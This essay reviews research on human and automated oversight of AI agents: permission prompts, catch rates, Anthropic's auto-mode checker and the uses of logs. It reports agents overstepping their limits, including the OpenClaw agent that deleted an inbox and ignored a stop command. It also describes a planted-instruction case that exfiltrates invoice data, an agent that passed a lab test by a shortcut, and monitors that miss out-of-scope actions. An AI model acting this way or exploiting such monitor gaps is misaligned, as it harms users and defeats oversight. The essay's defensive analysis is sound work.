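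One group approved or denied every action. The second group saw prompts for only the ten actions that a model had selected beforehand, which included all seven cases of overreach. The third group set a rule for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. They could allow the whole category, never allow it, or have the assistant ask each time.

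| | Every action | Model selects | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average time spent on decisions, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

There is no sign of the improvement in blocking that selective prompting is supposed to bring. The group with ten prompts blocked 5.7 percentage points less overreach than the group with 18, even though its sorter had made no mistakes on the overreach. Yan gives only raw averages for these two groups, so the difference may be chance.

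The ten-prompt group spent about 12 seconds on each prompt, while the group that saw everything spent 8. They may have been more careful, or the model may have selected harder decisions. Overreach also made up 70% of their prompts, up from 39% in the other group, but seeing it more often didn't make them block more of it either.

However, 18 prompts in one short session may be too few to wear people down. The testers in Anthropic's study did worst after 50 or more. Yan's experiment is therefore weak evidence about Maria's second month with an agent, when a design with fewer prompts should have its largest advantage.

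The third group's result is harder to explain. The table shows how often people approved each overreach action when the assistant asked.

| Overreach action | Every action | Model selects | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
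| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

People who had written rules approved more of every kind of overreach than people who were asked to approve each action. The comparison isn't quite fair, because people who had banned a category never saw prompts about it, so those who did see them were more willing to approve. But this can't explain the whole difference. Including what the rules blocked or allowed automatically, 60% of overreach still went ahead in the group with rules, compared with 40% in the other group.

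Participants mostly put off the decision until a prompt appeared, choosing "ask" for 114 of 140 rules (81%), "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Even for private information, 23 of 35 people chose "ask" and only ten chose "never", although a ban would have blocked two cases of overreach and no necessary action. They couldn't know that when they set the rule, so keeping the choice open was reasonable. But 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group did so because the user approved them at the prompt.

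Perhaps people relaxed when a prompt appeared because they felt that writing rules had already protected them. Yan's data can't show whether this happened. Participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control, so that feeling didn't indicate how much they blocked.

Yan recruited some of the third group after random assignment had ended, but the group's disadvantage was similar within the original random sample. After correction for multiple comparisons, its difference from the group that approved everything remained statistically significant, but its difference from the model-selected group did not.

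Overreach isn't always harmful, either. Someone who approves $12 of insurance may want it, and most people apparently saw nothing wrong with a call to the airport. Excluding that call, the first two groups would have blocked 68% and 60%, in the same order as before. But in the group with rules, the assistant asked about 56 actions that participants had said beforehand it should never take, and they approved 24 of them.

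### What a rejected plan shows

Approving a plan may prevent problems without making people better at catching the ones that remain. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, had 48 people oversee agents on live websites under four strategies. The strategy affected how often people faced a problematic action more reliably than whether they corrected one they could see. Agents took fewer problematic actions under plan-based strategies, but users' success at stopping such actions didn't improve as much.

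In interviews and comments, stepping in depended partly on whether people recognised that a moment called for their judgement, so having a pause button wasn't enough. Maria could use a plan to settle which airport she prefers before the agent starts, but the plan wouldn't make her notice when the agent later opens her passport file.

Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests. Anthropic doesn't report why users reject plans, and many of the likely reasons are unrelated to harm. A developer may prefer another method, want more detail, or realise that the original request left something out. Maria might reject a good plan because it has her leaving home at five in the morning. The difference in rejection rates therefore doesn't show that plan approval catches 13 times as many harms.

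If one plan in 100 were harmful and users rejected 39% of all plans, including every harmful one, 38 of every 39 rejections would still be of harmless plans. Users could also reject many plans and still accept most of the harmful ones. To measure a catch rate, researchers have to know which plans are flawed. He and colleagues did, and their participants distrusted only 14% of the flawed plans.

Still, the contrast suggests that people will read and argue with a plan even after they have stopped doing so with permission requests. Plans come up less often and concern something the user has opinions about. Software could also use the approved plan to decide which later actions to ask about. If Maria approved four steps and emailing her dentist wasn't one of them, that alone could be a reason to ask her before sending the email.

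### When fewer prompts catch more

Asking less often has a cost, because the sorter will let some harms through without a prompt. Let r be the sorter's recall, which is the share of harmful actions it selects for a prompt. Let c₁ be the user's catch rate on the selected prompts and c₀ the user's catch rate when the agent asks about everything. Selective prompts catch more harms if

r × c₁ > c₀, or equivalently c₁ > c₀ ÷ r

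If a sorter has a recall of 70%, users must catch more than 19.4% of the harms they are asked about (0.136 ÷ 0.7) to beat the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers. The table gives the break-even points for other sorters and users. The two lowest recalls come from the rules that paused 9 and 18 of the 29 attack actions.

| Sorter's recall | Users catch 5% when asked about everything | Users catch 13.6% | Users catch 59.6% |
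|---|---|---|---|
| 31% | 16.1% | 43.8% | Impossible |
| 62% | 8.1% | 21.9% | 96.0% |
| 70% | 7.1% | 19.4% | 85.1% |
| 100% | 5.0% | 13.6% | 59.6% |

Selective prompts do much better when people have nearly stopped reading, as in the 5% column, which matches the testers after 50 or more prompts. They can hardly do better when people still read everything carefully, as Yan's participants did. With perfect recall, the catch rate on the selected prompts had to exceed 59.6% for them to come out ahead, but it was 53.9%.

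Whether users can reach 19.4% depends on how selective prompting affects their attention. If fewer prompts kept them as alert as Anthropic's testers were early in a session, when the testers blocked about 17%, a sorter with 70% recall would let users catch 11.9% of all harms. That is below the testers' overall 13.6% but more than twice the 5% they blocked late in a session. Since Maria would get 60 prompts a day if the agent asked about everything, the late-session figure is probably the fairer comparison for her.

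The formula counts every harm equally, which makes a sorter based on stakes look worse than it is. Suppose the sorter selects the house deposit and the passport scan but never a duplicate charge. Maria's agent makes a duplicate charge about 2.2 times a year, and each of the two serious harms happens once in ten years. The sorter therefore selects about 8% of harms, and with recall that low, selective prompts could never break even against a 13.6% catch rate. But the serious harms account for 7,000 of the roughly 7,620 euros she can expect to lose each year. Weighting harms by value raises the sorter's recall to 92% and makes the break-even catch rate 14.8%.

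A sorter can therefore afford to miss many harms if they are the cheap, reversible ones.

### Catch rates when harm was common and when it was rare

In the experiments with the highest catch rates, a large share of what people reviewed was harmful. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to each approve or deny 12 requests from an agent involving email, shared documents and purchasing. Half of the requests were unsafe. People who saw a conventional prompt with a short description approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests and caught the other 45.0%.

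| Study | How common harm was | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Yan, asked about every action | 39% of actions | 60% |
| Wauters's browser game | About 34% of commands | About 67% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 50% of requests | 45% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues, silent defects | A third of tasks | 39% |
| Anthropic, paid testers | One command per session | 14% |
| *Coding With "Enemy"* | Sabotage during a five-hour job | 6% |

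The prevalence effect could be large enough to produce this pattern. If people's ability to recognise harm stays the same, moving from Yan's 59.6% to the testers' 13.6% takes a shift of about 1.3 standard deviations in how much evidence they require. Visual search experiments gave a combined estimate of about 1.8 standard deviations, though that is probably too high.

But the studies differ in several other ways that could also help explain the gap. In the first three, judging requests was the whole task, while the paid testers and the developers facing sabotage had programming work to do, and the harm was in commands or code. Hidden sabotage is also meant to fool people, unlike an offer of travel insurance. None of these studies varied how often harm occurred while keeping everything else the same, so they can't show how much of the gap comes from rarity.

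Selective prompting wouldn't put Maria in the upper half of the table anyway. Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful, and the sorter selects 5% of all actions and 70% of the harmful ones. For every 10,000 actions, Maria would get 500 prompts, and an average of 0.7 would be for harmful actions, or about one in 714. At three prompts a day, she would see a harmful action about every 238 days. Harmful actions would be 14 times as common among her prompts as if the agent asked about everything, but still much rarer than cancer in the radiologists' normal work.

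A more dependable benefit of showing only three prompts is that there is time for better ones. Hossain and colleagues studied harms that are invisible in the final request. In their main example, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so a standard prompt gives the user no reason to refuse.

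They tested four versions of the prompt with 20 people each.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests caught | Safe requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's original limits and a log in time order | 67.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

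In the last version, people could read that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would give the auditor those rows, but not whether this broke the user's instructions. Most of the improvement came from providing more information. Organising it may have helped further, but the estimated range included no effect, and people caught no more of the harms that depended on several linked steps.

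Sixty short prompts at 16 seconds each would take Maria about 16 minutes a day, while three detailed ones would take less than two minutes. If 70% of harmful actions triggered a prompt, the best detailed version would catch 53% of harms (0.7 × 0.758), compared with 45% for short prompts before every action. The 75.8% and 45% catch rates come from a study where half the requests were unsafe, so both would probably fall in ordinary use, and they might not fall equally.

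### An inbox that emptied too fast

Even a user who spots the harm immediately may be too late to prevent it. This happened to Meta researcher Summer Yue in February 2026, when her OpenClaw agent lost her instruction to wait and began deleting her emails. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), the same workflow had worked well for weeks on a test inbox, but her real inbox was much larger.

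Yue saw the deletions, recognised them as wrong and told the agent to stop, but it carried on. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* recounts that she couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer hosting it and had to kill every running process. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the agent deleted her whole inbox, while the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) puts the loss at hundreds of emails.

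Four of the five conditions for a catch held, all but the chance to stop the harm in time. Yue had asked for confirmation in a message to the model, so her request depended on the model's memory. Software enforces a confirmation prompt whether or not the model remembers the request. A working stop button on her phone would also have limited the damage.

A sorter that checks each action separately would have the same trouble with these deletions as someone reading the log, because each one is low-stakes by itself. It would have to count them, for example by allowing ten and asking the user before the eleventh.

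Speed was a milder problem for people who watched a browser agent in the experiment by Tang and colleagues. Eight of the 22 participants described switching between the agent's written plan and the live page, often missing actions because the page changed so quickly. The agent stopped before sensitive steps such as placing an order, but participants were frustrated that it had already chosen among several acceptable products without asking.

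### Undo, delays and payment confirmation

If software can reliably reverse an action, the agent doesn't need to ask the user before taking it. Waghmare and Sufi tested how well undo works, and it often failed in ordinary situations. In one test, an agent edited a file, someone else then changed a different paragraph, and the software restored the version from before the agent's edit. This removed the agent's mistake but also erased the other person's work in all four versions of the test. A method that compared the versions and removed only the agent's edit kept the later work. When both edits were on the same line, this method didn't change the file and left the conflict unresolved.

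If Maria's agent put a wrong date in a shared wedding plan and Tom then added his phone number, pressing "undo" could erase his number along with the wrong date. Maria would need a button that reverses only the agent's change instead of restoring the whole document to an earlier version.

Whether an action can be undone can also depend on details that few users would think about. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs containing unsaved text and then reopened them. In the versions they tested, Chromium and Firefox restored text from a plain text box, but Safari did not. None of the three restored text from a box that allowed formatting.

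Saving a copy before each change wouldn't have removed many prompts either. In the recorded tasks, it would have made 15 additions to files safe enough to run without asking. Only one was in a harmless task, so the number of prompts in harmless tasks would have fallen from 1,904 to 1,903. The other 14 were in tasks with planted instructions, where a prompt might have alerted the user.

A delay gives the user time to cancel without requiring an answer. Yan suggests, but didn't test, a short countdown before the agent goes ahead with a reversible action. A ten-second countdown would help Maria only if she happened to be looking at the screen. If the agent instead held payments to new recipients until she had had a day to read the log, she could still stop every harmful payment she recognised. With the illustrative figures from the start, this would raise her catch rate for harmful payments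 to new recipients from 3.4% to 6.7% without prompting her. It would also delay legitimate payments, and a fare might rise in the meantime.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) describes European rules that already require banks to show the payer the amount and recipient of a remote payment. Any change to either makes the approval code invalid. Under these rules, an agent that showed Maria a payment of 284 euros to the airline could not use her approval to send 2,840 euros to someone else.

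This protects her from a switch after she approves, but she still has to notice a wrong recipient on the screen, and a name and an amount may not be enough to reveal one. If a fraudster's email had convinced both Maria and her agent that her solicitor had changed banks, the screen could show the correct deposit and the fraudster's actual account, and she would probably approve the payment.

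## What automated checkers can take over, and what is left to the user

An automated checker can review all 60 actions Maria's agent takes each day without getting tired, and allow each one, block it or refer it to her. Anthropic's checker blocked 89% of dangerous commands, compared with 13.6% for human testers. But some of the agent's actions are harmful only because Maria didn't want them, and a checker can't catch those unless someone gives it her preferences.

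### How auto mode handles an action

Anthropic's checker for Claude Code is part of a setting called auto mode, which replaces most permission prompts. Anthropic's documentation describes how the software handles each action:

1. It applies any fixed rules the user has written, which can allow an action, forbid it or require a prompt. It ignores rules so broad that they would let almost any command through.
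2. It runs most low-risk actions at once, such as reading a file in the project.
3. It sends nearly everything else to the checker, which allows or blocks the action.
4. If the checker blocks an action, the agent learns the reason and looks for another way to do the job, or asks the user.
5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user.

If the checker fails to return a verdict, the software blocks the action.

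The checker reads the user's messages, the agent's actions and any standing instructions. It doesn't read the agent's explanations, because a persuasive one might lead it to a bad decision. It also doesn't normally read the web pages and files the agent has opened, since an attacker may have planted instructions in them. A separate scan looks for such instructions and warns the agent about them.

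In Maria's case, a checker like this would have her request for a flight and the agent's plan to send her passport scan to "Guest Verification". It could block the message even though it wouldn't have the hotel's email. The restriction matters more if the agent tries to delete "message 5534", because the checker may have no information about what that message is.

According to Anthropic's configuration guide, the checker blocks some actions, such as sending private data to outsiders, no matter what the user says. The user can override most other blocks, but only by describing the specific action. For example, asking the agent to "clean up the repo" (the project's files and their history) doesn't authorise it to overwrite that history.

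The checker first runs a fast filter that gives a yes or no, then a slower stage that reasons about whatever the filter flagged. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that in the March 2026 version, the filter alone flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees. The second stage cut that to 0.4%, but it raised the share of real overreach that got through from 6.6% to 17% in a test with 52 examples.

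At those rates, Maria's 60 daily actions would produce a false alarm about every four days. If one action in 10,000 were harmful, about one block in 49 would be justified, compared with one in 626 of her own alarms in the earlier example. She wouldn't hear about most of the false alarms, because the agent usually finds another way to do the task. The figures come from coding, though, and may not hold for email and shopping.

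Checkers can also help against planted instructions, which are hard for users to notice. In July 2026, Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, tested several coding agents with 72 such attacks, ten times each. According to Anthropic, which commissioned the test, 19% of attempts succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with full access and 5.8% when OpenAI's automatic review was on. None succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode. That was mostly due to the models themselves, since only 0.09% of attempts had succeeded against the newest ones without auto mode's checker.

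### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared auto mode with manual approval in real use. In May and June 2026, it took sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had opted in to data sharing. A model graded the severity of any harm from 0 to 10, and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A grade of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a company's live database. Harm graded 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Auto mode also had the lower rate at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

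These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on what gets flagged. Suppose people run 10,000 sessions in each mode, and 20 in each contain serious harm, all of which get flagged. If the safety systems flag a total of 317 manual sessions and 833 auto mode sessions, the shares are 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes are equally dangerous. Auto mode sessions might get more flags because they run longer. If they get fewer, auto mode's real advantage is larger than it looks.

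Users also chose their own mode. People working on live databases may have kept manual approval because the stakes were high, which would put more of the severe harm in that group. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Assigning modes at random would have dealt with this problem, but Anthropic didn't do that. It also published no session counts, so readers can't judge the role of chance. The result is encouraging, but it can't show that auto mode cut serious harm by more than half.

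On October 22, 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Many more people without technical training will now depend on a checker like this one, but the published safety data covers only Claude Code.

### Limits that nobody stated

When Anthropic launched auto mode in March, it warned that the checker might allow risky actions if the user's intent was ambiguous (Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*). Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring the Permission Gate* with AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests for maintenance work, such as cancelling old computing jobs, many of which left unclear which items the agent could touch. They ran the requests in April with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

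The agent attempted 142 actions that affected something outside the permitted set, and 115 of them (81%) went ahead. The checker doesn't review some kinds of action, and it let through 64 of the 91 it did review (70%). Ji and colleagues stress that this doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17% figure, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden items side by side.

A rerun in November helps explain the misses. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, gave the same requests to newer versions of three products. Claude Code's checker approved 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions and blocked 19 of 52 permitted ones, so it barely distinguished between the two. Across all three products, 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had looked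 up. For example, a user asked the agent to delete old files for a range of projects but didn't say to delete only the user's own files.

The researchers then added one statement of the limits to each request and had the checkers judge the same actions again.

| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved: original request | With limits stated | Permitted actions blocked: original request | With limits stated |
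|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex (OpenAI) | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code (Alibaba) | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The first column lists Claude Code at 67%, but it approved 13 of 24 actions (54%) in the original run. The figures differ because the checker doesn't always give the same answer. In three rounds of judging the same 24 actions, it approved 13, 10 and 16.

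Stronger models didn't reliably help while the limits were missing. More information about the items, such as who owned each file, didn't either, because an owner's name matters only if the agent has to respect ownership. That information became useful once the limits were explicit. When several models were given the same test, the miss rate was 9% with the limits alone and 1% when the checker was also given what the agent had looked up and the details of each item.

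Stating the limits helped the agents even more than it helped the checkers. When the agents redid the whole jobs with the limits stated, they attempted no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. Maria might prevent more harm with one sentence at the start ("don't change my other appointments") than by reading every prompt afterwards.

That reading is optimistic because Yang and colleagues took their statements from the test's answer key, so the statements were always complete and correct. Maria, by contrast, would have to think of the dentist before the agent did. It's also debatable whether a checker makes a mistake when it allows an action nobody ruled out, though it could have had the agent ask.

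### Choices the user never saw

To ask the right question, software must first detect when the agent has made a choice the user might care about. AgentMonBench, released in October 2026, tests this. For one part of the benchmark, Sun, Yan and colleagues (*What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, 2026) took 100 real coding sessions in which a developer had objected to something the agent did. They cut each record off just before the objection and asked eight models to name the decision that most needed the user's confirmation.

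The models' average scores for agreement with the correct answer were only 0.26 to 0.51, where 1 is full agreement, even though their instructions stated that every session contained such a decision.

A monitor in ordinary use also has to avoid false alarms. Sun and colleagues gave three of the models 50 sessions with a choice worth raising and 50 without. They tested both the raw record and a version in which software had grouped related events by task. The last column again gives sensitivity (d′), where 0 is guessing.

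| Model and record | Raised an alert when needed | Raised an alert when not needed | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, raw | 90% | 88% | 0.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, grouped | 94% | 84% | 0.6 |
| Kimi K3, raw | 50% | 40% | 0.3 |
| Kimi K3, grouped | 58% | 30% | 0.7 |
| GLM-5.3, raw | 46% | 36% | 0.3 |
| GLM-5.3, grouped | 54% | 16% | 1.1 |

GPT-5.6 Luna raised an alert about nearly everything, so its high catch rate is misleading. Grouping the record helped all three models, which suggests that some of the difficulty is in finding the evidence. GLM-5.3 with a grouped record had the best result, but it still missed almost half of the choices that mattered.

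These were all coding sessions, and some choices in a personal agent's work should be easier to spot. A program can tell that an email to a dentist wasn't part of a request about flights, but it's much harder to tell that Maria would have minded a two-hour stopover.

### What only the user can settle

Suppose two people give their agents the same request, and both agents cancel a dentist's appointment so that the user can make a flight. One user is delighted, but the other objects because she had waited four months for the appointment. The logs are identical, so a checker that reads only the logs couldn't allow one cancellation and block the other. The same problem arises when an agent buys a $12 insurance policy or tells a colleague why the user is away.

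When Anthropic examined some of its own checker's misses, it found that in most of them the checker had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that something the user had said authorised the action.

An agent could learn some of Maria's wishes from her past choices, and that may be enough for a preference like aisle seats. It works less well for rare decisions, which include most of the expensive ones, because there are few past choices to learn from. Past behaviour can also mislead, since Maria may have sent her passport to three hotels without wanting a fourth to have it.

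This suggests a division of labour in which software reads everything and Maria answers a few questions about what she wants. On the agent's bad day, it might work like this:

| What the agent wants to do | Who decides | How |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for a flight on 11 July | Software | She asked for 11 June |
| Send her passport scan to "Guest Verification" | Software | A fixed rule keeps identity documents from new addresses |
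| Email Tom her arrival time | Software | She asked for this |
| Cancel the dentist | Maria | "Would you rather miss the dentist or fly later?" |
| Let the airline keep her card | Maria | "May shops store your card?" |
| Check fares every morning | Maria | "May I rebook if the price drops, or only tell you?" |

She would answer three questions, none requiring technical knowledge, about a job that left 12 lines in the log. Her answer about stored cards could apply to every later purchase. The agent could ask about the dentist as soon as it read her calendar, before it chose a flight.

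The software should then store her answers as fixed rules. Claude Code's checker applies limits that a user states in conversation, but it rereads them from the conversation each time. Anthropic's documentation warns that a limit can disappear when the software condenses a long conversation, and recommends a fixed rule when a user needs a guarantee. Summer Yue's agent lost her instruction to wait in much the same way.

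When an action plainly breaks a rule, the software should block it instead of showing a warning, since most of the developers in *Coding With "Enemy"* accepted malicious code despite a warning. Maria could still overrule some blocks, but she would have to say exactly what she wanted.

The weak point is the questions to the user. People don't always answer them in line with their own wishes, as when Yan's participants approved actions they had earlier ruled out. The questions also help only if the agent asks them. Yang and colleagues recommend asking whenever the limits are uncertain, but they didn't measure how often that would be, and a product that asks 20 questions per trip has brought back the problem of too many prompts. There is also commercial pressure to ask fewer questions. Auto mode encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, which is convenient,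 but Claude may then skip a question that matters to the user, such as the one about the dentist.

### Why keep a log that few people read

A log can still be valuable to users when software reads all of it, even if someone like Maria opens it only once a year.

When something goes wrong, the user needs the log to repair the damage. If she sees only "Your agent shared a document", she can't tell whether to replace her passport. She can use the log to find out which file went to which address, and when, or which 40 emails the agent deleted.

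A log is also evidence in a dispute. If the airline refuses to change the July ticket, it matters whether the agent requested July or the website changed the date. The agent's maker may be a party to the dispute, so Maria should be able to download a copy that the maker can't alter.

Reading a log occasionally can also teach people how their agent works, even when the result looks fine. *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh's July 2026 primer from the research institute Data & Society, describes an agent that had to calculate the average speed of a group of fruit flies. It measured one fly and used that fly's speed for the whole group. The fly happened to be close to average, so the answer passed the laboratory's test. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had worked. Maria might similarly learn that her agent always books with the first airline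 it opens, and tell it to compare prices.

The strongest argument is that one user's report can protect other users. Suppose a fault makes an agent book the wrong month for 10,000 people. With the illustrative figures from the start, about 670 of them (6.7%) would find the error in the log and recognise it. If one in 20 of those reported it, the maker would receive about 34 reports, which should be plenty to find and fix the fault for everyone. A catch rate that gives Maria little protection can therefore work well across a large group, but it works badly for rare faults. If only 100 people were affected, the chance of even one report would be about 29%.

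Anthropic has already used this kind of reporting to test its checker. The 52 examples of overreach in the test came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The real sessions in AgentMonBench also came from developers who objected to what their agents had done and shared the records.

These benefits depend on records that people can use. Passi and Singh cite a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, totaling more than 7,000 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Few people would read that much to settle a dispute over 284 euros.

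### Who takes the blame

The more a company shows users about what their agents do, the easier it is to say they should have noticed a problem. Passi and Singh argue that current designs risk turning users into "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame for failures that others helped cause. They point to OpenAI's 2025 announcement of ChatGPT's agent mode, which told users "you're always in control".

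In their view, people can step in effectively only if they understand what the agent can do, can see what it is doing and have real control over it. Makers tend to add pause buttons and confirmation prompts, which are easier to build than a usable account of the agent's work. They want makers and the organisations that use agents to share the responsibility, with access to records after an incident, independent review and clear ways to report failures.

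The fieldwork took place in a computational biology laboratory, and the primer doesn't show that companies have used logs to reject consumers' complaints. But the experiments on checking strongly support the argument. If people who read an agent's records still miss most of the harm, an unread line in a log is very poor evidence that Maria accepted what happened.

That is a reason to limit what a log can be used to prove against her. Hiding the log would be a mistake, because she would then have less evidence against the company. Her responsibility could reasonably depend on what the software asked her. Missing the dentist was her decision if the software asked whether she would rather do that and she said yes, but not if the cancellation appeared on line 6 of 12 in a log she never opened.

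Under European law, oversight also begins with a system's design, but only for high-risk AI. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, override their output and stop them. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk uses, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to December 2027 at the latest.

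The dates make little difference to Maria, because high-risk uses include things like screening job applicants and judging people's creditworthiness. An agent sold for screening applicants would fall under Article 14, but one that books flights and sends emails for its owner generally would not. The Act also exempts personal, non-professional activity from the duties it places on those who use AI systems. So Article 14 obliges neither Maria to check her agent nor its maker to give her a realistic chance of doing so.
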